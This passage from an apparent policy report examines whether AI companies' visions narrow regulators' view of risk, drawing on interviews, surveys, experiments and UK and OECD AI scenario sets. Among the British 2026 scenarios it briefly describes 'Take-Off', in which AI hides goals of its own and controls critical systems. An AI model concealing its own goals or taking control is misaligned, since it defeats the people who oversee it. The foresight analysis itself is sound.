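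That gap is the strongest candidate in these texts for a case where company visions, which also tend to assume very capable AI, narrowed the risks regulators considered. But the working group's marginal-risk test explains the gap at least as well, and so does Wiener's wish for a bill that could pass after a veto. Hospital regulators and product liability law may also cover part of the danger.

The claim that talk of catastrophe pushed everyday harms aside has less support. California's governor signed SB 53 and the chatbot law two weeks apart. He vetoed a bill that would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, but he objected that it was too broad and did not say that catastrophe was more urgent.

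Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, could strengthen the case that companies set the limits. While states can legislate, one state can add what another left out, as Illinois did with audits. Anthropic's draft would not override child-safety and civil-rights laws, so the chatbot rules should stay in force. But it would replace state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, and according to Hashim it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If Congress passed the draft in that form, only Congress could extend it to cover a danger the drafters had missed. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption clause.

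## Interviews, news records and experiments

Drafts and amendments seldom show what officials had in mind, so researchers have interviewed people who work on AI policy, surveyed legislators, searched news reports for signs of industry influence and run experiments. Insiders mostly say that companies have a lot of influence over which problems get discussed. However, the largest experiments on the public have found no consistent sign that warnings about human extinction make people care less about the harms AI is already causing.

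### What insiders say about company influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February of that year, before any American state had passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. One interviewee worked for Congress and another used to. The rest came from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, and four of them worked in Europe. The researchers didn't approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

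The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding research that needs a company's computing power |
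| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Some of the agenda-setting that interviewees described comes close to narrowing the range of risks discussed. An AI ethics researcher said that developers keep discussion on the text and images their models produce, so policing, military and surveillance uses get ignored. When someone raises those uses, the researcher said, companies reply that they aren't involved in them. The same researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of ethical AI, which leaves out effects on jobs and inequality. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using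 the military's own statistics.

An expert at a technical research organisation thought that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments defer to it. If so, officials may well be treating several firms' endorsements as independent when they share a source.

Showing people a list makes them more likely to mention what is on it. People at advocacy groups may also overestimate how often companies win officials' attention, because they compete with companies for it. But most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Critics of the industry had little reason to play down its power, so this answer makes the rest of what they said more believable.

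The interviewees mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and some also worried about rules that favoured certain goals at the expense of others. Only the last fear is about narrowing the risks regulators consider. The interviews are therefore good evidence that insiders think companies influence the agenda, but much weaker evidence that companies do so by describing a particular future.

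### What legislators say they worry about

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of lawmakers. It asked American state legislators about AI in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 7,355 legislators emailed, 129 replied, or about 2%.

When asked to choose between two statements, 73% of respondents agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than a problem that would be easy to deal with. About 65% wanted to start regulating immediately. Republicans and Democrats differed little on either question, but they disagreed about whom to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On specific questions about ethics or security, both parties ranked academics second or third out of seven groups.

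Legislators who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it, so the percentages may not hold for the other 98%. But the answers show that some politicians worried about ordinary harms before developers' warnings of catastrophe were widely reported.

The same researchers studied how four state laws passed, and in one case the sponsor removed a provision that addressed a risk. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that help decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the algorithms were free from bias. Opponents denied there was any racial bias to correct, so the sponsor dropped the requirement and kept only a rule letting the public inspect how the algorithms worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. It seems that no AI developer's account of the future was involved.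 One of the bill's strongest supporters was a bail industry group, whose members stood to lose business to the algorithms.

More recent polls cover narrower questions. In YouGov research for the policy network Appraise, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, 67% of British MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. Both are present-day harms. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, which suggests many would have needed someone to explain it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covers a March 2026 poll in which most of the 40 state legislators who responded used AI in their own work.

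Chatbots may be giving companies a new way to reach officials. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). The survey doesn't show that chatbots repeat their developers' forecasts. A researcher could test whether they do by asking each company's model how quickly AI will change the economy and comparing the answers with what the company's chief executive has written.

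### Counting tactics in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technologies. Two researchers then read each article and together recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms.

Most instances fell into two categories. One, "discourse and epistemic influence", covers attempts to shape public debate and research. The other, "elusion of law", covers breaking laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

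The ranking says less than it seems to, because the categories differ in size. Discourse contains ten of the 27 mechanisms and elusion of law contains six. If the researchers had assigned labels at random, the expected shares would have been

10 ÷ 27 ≈ 37% and 6 ÷ 27 ≈ 22%

and these two categories would still have come out on top.

The choice of articles also affected the results. The team took 25 from a collection its members had built while discussing capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the team's own articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. This difference probably reflects what the team members chose to collect and what Reuters chose to report, since companies presumably lobbied just as much around the events covered in both sets. The readers initially picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had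 none in common for 35, but they later discussed each case and agreed on labels.

Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the team adds that they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The 249 instances in 100 articles could describe either a captured government or one that resisted every time, so their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency depends on other evidence and on their own judgement.

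The team's list of arguments is more useful for judging narrowing. They found 11 recurring arguments that companies and officials used to justify industry-friendly policy. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and competitiveness in 12. None of the 11 was about catastrophe, even though some of the articles came from the months around the Bletchley Park summit. This isn't conclusive, because under its rules the team might not have counted a warning about extinction as a justification. But it fits the interviews, in which companies also influenced the agenda mostly by arguing that regulation does economic harm, and much less by talking about catastrophe.

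### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics nevertheless think that talk of extinction does the most damage. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 call by the editors of *Nature* to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee took a similar view. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

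*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into two steps. First, talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Second, the hype draws effort away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case neither caused the other. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less work on bias or fraud, since companies worry about harms that could damage their brands.

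Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the simplest form of the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and all the others were American. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

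The extinction headlines raised people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
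| The same | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| The same | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, they could expect three or four false alarms even if the headlines had no effect at all:

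69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the critics. It just missed the significance threshold after correction, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ, though the mix of countries and the number of statements each person rated had both changed.

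This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias and job losses. It doesn't show the effect of years of such headlines, and it isn't direct evidence about officials. Emma Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

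The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

US policymaking so far is mostly evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after leading developers signed a statement on extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, find state lawmakers working on children's mental health, automated decisions and worst-case catastrophes in the same session. But a list of bills can't show how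 many more would have addressed automated decisions if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

### Which warnings move people

Warning about extinction is also a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

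The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and they wanted to know which messages would build support for regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

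Trippenbach and colleagues also found, in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, that the public ranks AI low among its problems. They argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues to which the public gives low priority. Companies could then have a strong influence on the agenda without changing public opinion, even though present harms would have the advantage if politicians simply followed that opinion.

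### Stories sent to 7,300 legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on legislators. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan think tank, the researchers emailed about 7,300 American state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Each legislator received one of six versions at random. Some versions told a story, such as America's growing competition with China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a faulty facial recognition match. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control version only described the think tank.

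The researchers counted who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended the webinar. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control version, and stories raised it by 34%. They treat the two as equally effective. Stories and facts about ethics were also as effective as those about competition.

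These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 10% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to 13.4%, or about one more legislator in every 30.

The experiment supports the idea that a good story can get legislators to read about a technology. It gives no sign that the stories companies like to tell about winning a race work better than a story about a man the police arrested by mistake. If companies dominate the agenda, it may be because they can afford to tell their stories more often. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

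Legislators in states with little experience of AI policy responded more, so early messages may matter most. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that lobbying works by supplying what overstretched offices lack. But clicking on a link takes almost no effort, and the researchers did not measure whether anybody changed their mind or dropped another issue to make time for AI.

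### Imagining one outcome

An older experiment comes closer to testing how narrowing could happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist John Carroll reported asking people, before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then judged the victory they had imagined more likely, although they had learned nothing new about the election.

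Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A chief executive who writes an essay describing daily life with superintelligence asks readers to do much the same thing as Carroll's participants did.

People also seem to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and tired muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who had to picture vague and unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to. A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could therefore seem more likely than a future that is harder to picture, such as hospitals slowly changing their software over thirty years.

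These experiments were small, concerned matters the participants had no responsibility for, and measured judgements made minutes after the exercise. An official who spends months on a plan has time to correct a first impression and has colleagues who may disagree with it.

Carroll's result also helps explain why Hoes and Gilardi found no crowding out. Only one candidate can win an election, so anyone who thinks Carter's chances have gone up must think Ford's have gone down. Extinction and biased hiring software could both happen, so a reader can become more worried about one without becoming less worried about the other. But many of the futures that matter for narrowing exclude each other. For example, AI can't transform the economy within five years and also take thirty years to do it. An experiment on whether company visions narrow planning should therefore measure beliefs about rival futures,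 rather than about risks that can coexist, like those in the extinction studies.

### How insiders and experiments can both be right

Insiders and survey participants also describe different limits. A regulator with a fixed number of staff has to choose which risks to consider, whereas a survey participant can rate every risk at nine out of ten.

Suppose an agency has ten people working on AI, all of them on discrimination and fraud. After hearing developers' warnings, the minister moves four of them to testing whether models can help build weapons. All ten might be as worried about discrimination as before, and would say so in a survey, but the staff working on present harms has shrunk by 40%. If the minister instead hires four new people to do the testing, the agency takes on a new risk without cutting its work on discrimination and fraud.

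Researchers need budget records, rather than opinion surveys, to tell which of these happens. Britain mostly took the second course, by setting up a new AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work, but bias remained part of British planning because the equality and data protection regulators still had to deal with it. To find out whether those regulators lost resources, a researcher would have to compare their AI staff and spending before and after 2023.

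The disagreement also arises partly because the sources are discussing different messages. Insiders were talking about everything companies do to influence policy, including dinners, lobbying and warnings about China. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about extinction, a risk that academics and campaigners also warn about and that many companies never mention. Their result gives good reason to doubt that extinction talk makes the public forget present harms, but little reason to doubt what a former congressional staffer says about companies' influence in Washington.

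### The experiment nobody seems to have run

An experiment could test more directly whether company visions narrow the range of futures and risks that regulators consider. Researchers would recruit officials who write risk registers and plans, and give them all the same short factual briefing on an AI system. A random half would also read a company's account of the future, while the rest would read a text of the same length and quality that made no forecast. Everyone would then list the futures their agency should prepare for and divide 100 days of staff time among them. People who didn't know which text each official had read would count the distinct futures and risks.

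Dividing a fixed number of days forces officials to make a trade-off that ratings let them avoid. If company visions narrow planning, officials who read one should list fewer futures or give nearly all the days to one. If the visions widen planning, those officials should list risks that other officials miss. Researchers could also tell half the readers that the text came from a university, to test whether officials respond to the company's authority or to the story itself.

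The main difficulty is finding enough officials. Suppose they normally list five futures, with a standard deviation of two, and reading the vision removes half a future on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 250 people

Few governments have 500 officials working on AI.

An earlier study of legislators suggests a way around this. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) gave lawmakers in one American state research on pending bills. The study covered 16 bills, and about 75 legislators were each briefed on four chosen at random, making some 300 briefings in all (Zelizer, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Niskanen Center). Each legislator's views on the other 12 bills served as a comparison. Each official could likewise assess a dozen uses of AI, with a company vision attached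 to a few chosen at random.

Experiments on politicians are possible. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) showed invented news reports to Dutch and Swiss politicians and asked whether they would act on them. The politicians reacted more to negative news, so a new experiment should include a frightening company vision as well as a hopeful one. It is uncertain how far results from the public apply to officials. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* found that legislators largely resembled the public in what they knew about the costs of proposals and how much they learned from expert research. But specialist agency staff may resist a vision that would persuade a legislator, or may be more attached to it because they have read so many like it.

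The hardest problem to design around is that most officials who work on AI have already read about the companies' visions, so the comparison group would not be free of them. If both groups listed the same few futures, researchers couldn't tell whether the visions had no effect or had their full effect years earlier. Researchers could reduce this problem by using a technology that officials haven't heard much about, or by recruiting people in their first weeks at an agency and asking them again a year later.

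## Which futures governments' own AI scenarios cover

Several governments and international bodies have published AI scenarios for testing their plans. Anyone can check which futures these scenarios include, so they are unusually direct evidence of whether the range of futures officials consider has narrowed. They cover more than critics of company influence might expect. But a few futures and risks have dropped out between editions, and officials don't always use the scenarios they have.

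### Two British sets and an international one

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and long-term planning, drew up five AI scenarios in 2023 for the Bletchley summit and later published them as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office started from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how far countries cooperate. Setting each to high or low gives 32 combinations. Officials removed the least coherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted to help choose the final five.

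The office rewrote the set in June 2026, in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Job losses became a sixth uncertainty, which doubles the number of possible combinations to 64, but there are still only five scenarios:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows after 2028, and AI does little for the economy.
- **Open Frontier:** progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best closed ones, bringing cheap AI and serious misuse.
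- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most remote work, people stay involved, and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI is equally capable, two American companies dominate, and unemployment reaches recession levels.
- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at almost everything, hides goals of its own and controls critical systems.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, took a simpler approach. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios that differ only in how fast AI's abilities improve: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has two variants, such as one in which AI works well on a computer but not in the physical world. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and concludes that the evidence can't rule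 out any of them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the main international review of the science, includes the same four scenarios, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains in its summary. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers loss of control separately, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

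| | UK, 2023 | UK, 2026 | OECD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 5 | 5 | 4, with 8 variants |
| What separates them | Five uncertainties | Six uncertainties | Pace of progress |
| Outside experts thanked by name who worked for AI companies | 8 of 29 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 9 |
| Capability stalls | It slows | It slows | Yes |
| Capability runs far ahead of adoption | Partly | No, but the office admits it could happen | Not varied |
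| Leading firms fail or merge | Investors lose interest | Yes, though the largest survive | Not varied |
| Open-weight models spread widely | Yes | Yes | Not varied |
| Public ownership or strict limits | Very little | State control abroad, but no halt to development | Not varied |
| People lose control of AI | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Not varied |
| People gradually lose work or political power | Mainly work | Both | Not varied |

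The 2026 British scenarios cover much of what company essays leave out, including mass unemployment and profits that flow overseas. In the Transformation Economy scenario, people override AI less and less until they have little influence over decisions. The Open Frontier scenario comes close to the future that American frontier laws seem not to cover, in which people depend on unreliable AI. Businesses give AI a lot of autonomy although it still needs regular human help, and some systems cause outages. But most of the harm in that scenario comes from attackers and rogue systems, not from ordinary mistakes like the wrong doses in the hospital example.

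European exercises address narrower questions, so they don't fit the table. *What can Europe's AI-future look like?* (Beckert and Cuhls) discusses five scenarios for 2040 that European Commission representatives developed with experts. Europe catches up in AI in three of them. A later project, *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), has three scenarios for European research and innovation, and one of its priorities is greater competitiveness through adoption. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, published four AI-driven scenarios for adult skills in 2040.

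These are reasonable questions for bodies responsible for research and training. But a group that measures success by catching up probably won't spend much time considering which uses of AI Europe would be better off without.

### What dropped out between the British editions

Readers can usually tell which futures a set of scenarios leaves out, but not why. The 2026 British set is more useful because an annex explains how each scenario changed.

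The 2023 set included a scenario called "AI Disappoints", which the Government Office for Science later renamed "Slow Burn" and rewrote because AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Even the lowest capability score now means AI substantially better than 2026's. By contrast, Hobbs and colleagues kept a scenario in which AI progress largely stops at its October 2025 level.

The British office had good evidence for this change. It cites figures from the evaluation group METR on the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 180 times as long:

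23 months ÷ log₂(180) ≈ 3 months per doubling

An official who had seen these figures could conclude that AI was improving quickly without reading a chief executive's essay. Models have since advanced well beyond the level at which they stall in the OECD's first scenario. Progress could still stall later in the decade, so a plan that relies on further gains should be tested against that possibility.

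There is less evidence for a second change. Both editions score their scenarios from 1 to 5, and the next table pairs each old scenario with its successor.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | 2026 successor | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | Take-Off | 5 | 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | 4 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 |
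| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 open access, 3 use | Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
| None | | | Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 |

The "Wild West" row also shows the score for open access, because that is the main feature Open Frontier inherited.

In the 2023 set, the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability with low adoption. The office later merged it with another scenario because both dealt with AI that doesn't do what people intend. The merged scenario has high adoption, so the new set has no future in which AI is extremely capable but few organisations use it. Zuckerberg's and Amodei's essays don't cover that future either.

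The older scenario was only a rough version of that future, because its most powerful tools appeared in the late 2020s and had little time to spread by 2030. The two scales also differ, because even the lowest adoption score in 2026 means widespread use.

The omission was deliberate. In a list of limitations, the Government Office for Science explains that it generally assumed higher capability would lead to higher adoption, because people trust reliable systems and find more uses for them. It adds that laws, culture and slow-moving organisations could prevent this. Policymakers who take only the five scenarios into a workshop won't see that warning.

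Slow adoption is hardly far-fetched. The office reports that about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that less than a third of employees in those firms did so. If all firms were the same size, that would be at most about 8% of employees:

0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 8%

Large firms adopt AI more often, so the true share could be higher.

The Government Office for Science also dropped the potential for bias, which it had listed in 2023 as part of its "safety" uncertainty. In 2026 it renamed that uncertainty "security" and listed alignment, control, interpretability and malicious use under it. The office said only that the new titles reflected the context more clearly. But the AI Security Institute, which the government had already steered away from work on bias, helped write the new scenarios. The government's own priorities therefore seem a more likely cause than anything a company said.

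### Who helped write them

The 2023 scenarios include a future with high AI capability and low use, but the 2026 scenarios don't. AI companies employed 28% of the outside experts named in the 2023 set, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and five of his colleagues, compared with 13% in 2026. This is the opposite of what we would expect if company staff narrowed these exercises by taking part.

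This is only weak evidence against the simplest account of influence, because more than 70 experts contributed in 2023, many of them unnamed, and it's impossible to tell from a list of names who argued for what. The eight shortlisted scenarios that lost the vote would be a better place to look for futures that someone raised and the group dropped.

Companies can also influence officials they never meet, through their publications. The 2026 document cites 11 Anthropic publications and two by Sam Altman. Most of the Anthropic ones concern products, misuse or how people use AI, rather than visions of the future. The office cites one of Altman's when reporting that developers are confident they know how to build artificial general intelligence, but it also notes that experts disagree about what is needed and advises policymakers not to fixate on the term.

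The exercises also share people and sources. Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, later advised on or reviewed the British set, and Docherty, a co-author, had contributed to the 2023 set. The OECD paper received comments from writers of the International AI Safety Report, which then used the paper's scenarios, and the British office cites the report. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, ranges from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion and also drew on an edition of the Safety Report.

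A minister who finds similar futures in all four documents should therefore not treat them as four independent opinions. Still, the documents aren't simply copies of one another, since the OECD kept a scenario in which AI progress stalls that the British office left out.

### Futures left out on purpose

The British office excluded new action by the UK government from both sets of scenarios. Officials want to use the scenarios to test policies, and a scenario that already contained a policy could not be used to test it. In 2023 the office also left out any largely favourable future, because most experts thought that reaching one would require government action. It added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities.

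That rule doesn't explain the absence of strict limits imposed by other countries. In Take-Off, China has nationalised its AI industry and a partnership between the US government and leading firms controls the best models. The major powers do not agree to halt or cap development in any scenario. Officials may have thought such an agreement implausible in June 2026, and the hostile reception in Washington that September for developers' calls to slow down suggests they had reason to. But a halt would matter a great deal to a country that was building data centres for models that were then never developed.

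The largest companies also survive in the scenarios. In Slow Burn, a market crash in 2028 destroys many start-ups, but big technology firms prove resilient. In Transformation Economy, some leading developers collapse after losing their customers to two stronger rivals. Neither scenario follows a hospital or ministry whose supplier has failed, although 23andMe's bankruptcy showed how much can depend on what happens after a company fails.

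### From scenarios to budgets and laws

A government may describe a future in detail without preparing for it. The 2026 British scenarios open with a notice that they are "not a statement of policy", and the office doesn't estimate how likely each one is. By contrast, the European Commission asserts in its *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* that such insights are embedded in its policymaking and planning. To test that claim, a researcher would need to find a budget, staff post or legal duty that exists because of a particular scenario.

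Much of the material is cut before it reaches a ministry. An OECD expert group (2024) identified 38 future risks from AI and 66 policy options, then chose the ten most important of each for its report. Nobody can act on 38 risks at once, but readers who see only the top ten won't know what the 28 risks (74%) that the group left out were.

Officials can narrow a broad set of scenarios when they use it, as Britain's health department did when it adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its own plans. According to the Government Office for Science, the department "treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption". It therefore used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption. In both scenarios it left out, public attitudes hold back the use of AI in healthcare.

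The department had a reasonable case for its scenarios, since very capable AI by 2030 was sensible to plan for and these three futures would put the most strain on the health service. It also left the depth of adoption open for discussion. But a health service could easily buy capable AI that doctors and patients are slow to use, and none of the three scenarios would test a budget against that. The department interviewed people from the AI sector only after choosing its scenarios, so those interviews can't explain the choice. The published account lists no policy or budget that changed because of the exercise.

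Even a scenario team's firmest advice may have little effect. The Government Office for Science concluded from the 2023 scenarios that reducing bias, teaching people to use AI safely, and cooperating more closely with other countries would help in almost any future. Yet the government moved the AI Security Institute away from work on bias, and in February 2025 Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration from an international AI summit in Paris.

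The governing party had changed since the office did its work, and ministers may have objected to the declaration's text rather than to cooperation. Other British regulators still dealt with bias. Even so, the government acted against two of the three recommendations despite having its own advisers' analysis, and no company needed to hide the alternatives for that to happen.

A government can also pursue something that is dangerous in a scenario. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) aimed to increase AI adoption across the UK to boost growth and provide jobs. In Transformation Economy, the scenario with the highest adoption, British growth falls because workers lose their wages and profits go abroad. The plan predates the scenario, and adoption could still be good for Britain if the gains stayed there. A ministry that took the scenario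 seriously would need a budget for retraining and some way to replace lost income tax, as well as an adoption target.

Loss of control is the scenario that has advanced furthest into rules, through California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Neither measure prepares for mass unemployment or for people gradually handing decisions to machines, though British officials have described both scenarios in detail. Safety reports from developers would do little about either. Governments would have to fund much of the preparation themselves, including welfare, training and enough skilled staff to question an AI system's recommendations.

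## Ways to bring out unstated assumptions

When Britain's health department tested its plans against the government's AI scenarios, it stated that it was assuming highly capable AI. Many plans rely on assumptions without stating them, and officials can't question an assumption that nobody has noticed. Planners in companies, armies and research programmes have developed methods for finding unstated assumptions. A government could use these methods on its own plans, or on a vision it receives from an AI company.

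### Where the term "official future" comes from

After the Second World War, the US military used scenarios to imagine what its opponents might do. In the 1960s Herman Kahn, who had played an important part in that work, introduced scenarios to companies, including the oil firm Royal Dutch/Shell. Scearce and Fulton credit Pierre Wack, a Shell planner in the 1970s, with realising that he could affect decisions only by getting inside the minds of the people making them.

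Peter Schwartz, who also worked on scenarios at Shell and later co-founded Global Business Network, popularised the term "Official Future" for what those people already believed. *Planning for Multiple Futures* (O'Keefe, 2000), a review of Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*, explains that an organisation's Official Future is the scenario it thinks most likely or the one it most wants. The two are easy to confuse, since a ministry that has promised growth from AI has a reason to expect it. The phrase had reached magazines by 1992, when Art Kleiner wrote "The End of the Official Future", an article listed in Schwartz's bibliography about why a Californian power company had stopped building nuclear plants.

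O'Keefe retells Schwartz's favourite example. Shell asked Schwartz's team how the price of natural gas might fall. The Soviet Union had vast reserves it had never fully opened to the market, so the team looked for politicians whose rise would suggest that this was about to change. One of the few they picked was Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then obscure. When he began to rise, Shell took it as a sign that the reserves might open up, and avoided some disastrous investments.

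Shell's plans depended on Soviet gas staying off the market, and its scenario team found both that assumption and an early sign that it might fail. The example shows the reasoning well, but people who sold scenario planning for a living have told it many times, and nobody seems to have counted the scenarios that gave no useful warning.

Scearce and Fulton turn the idea into a procedure. Planners interview people inside the organisation about what they consider certain and uncertain, and read its strategy for implied beliefs. They write these up as a draft official future, which they show to the same people and then test on outsiders. They discuss the disagreements with whoever makes the decisions. A government planning for AI would have to choose its outsiders carefully. If they all worked for the AI companies that the official future came from, they would find very little wrong with it.

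### Assumption-Based Planning

Interviews bring out what people believe, but a plan can also depend on something that none of them thought to mention. Assumption-Based Planning therefore starts from the plan. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extending current trends into a single future had begun to look risky. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

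1. List the plan's assumptions and pick out the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force the plan to change.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, meaning events or thresholds that show an assumption getting weaker or stronger.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption turn out the way the planners want.
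5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Shaping actions and hedges are easy to mix up. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, Dewar gives the example of someone driving to a dinner date in an unreliable car. Getting the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge.

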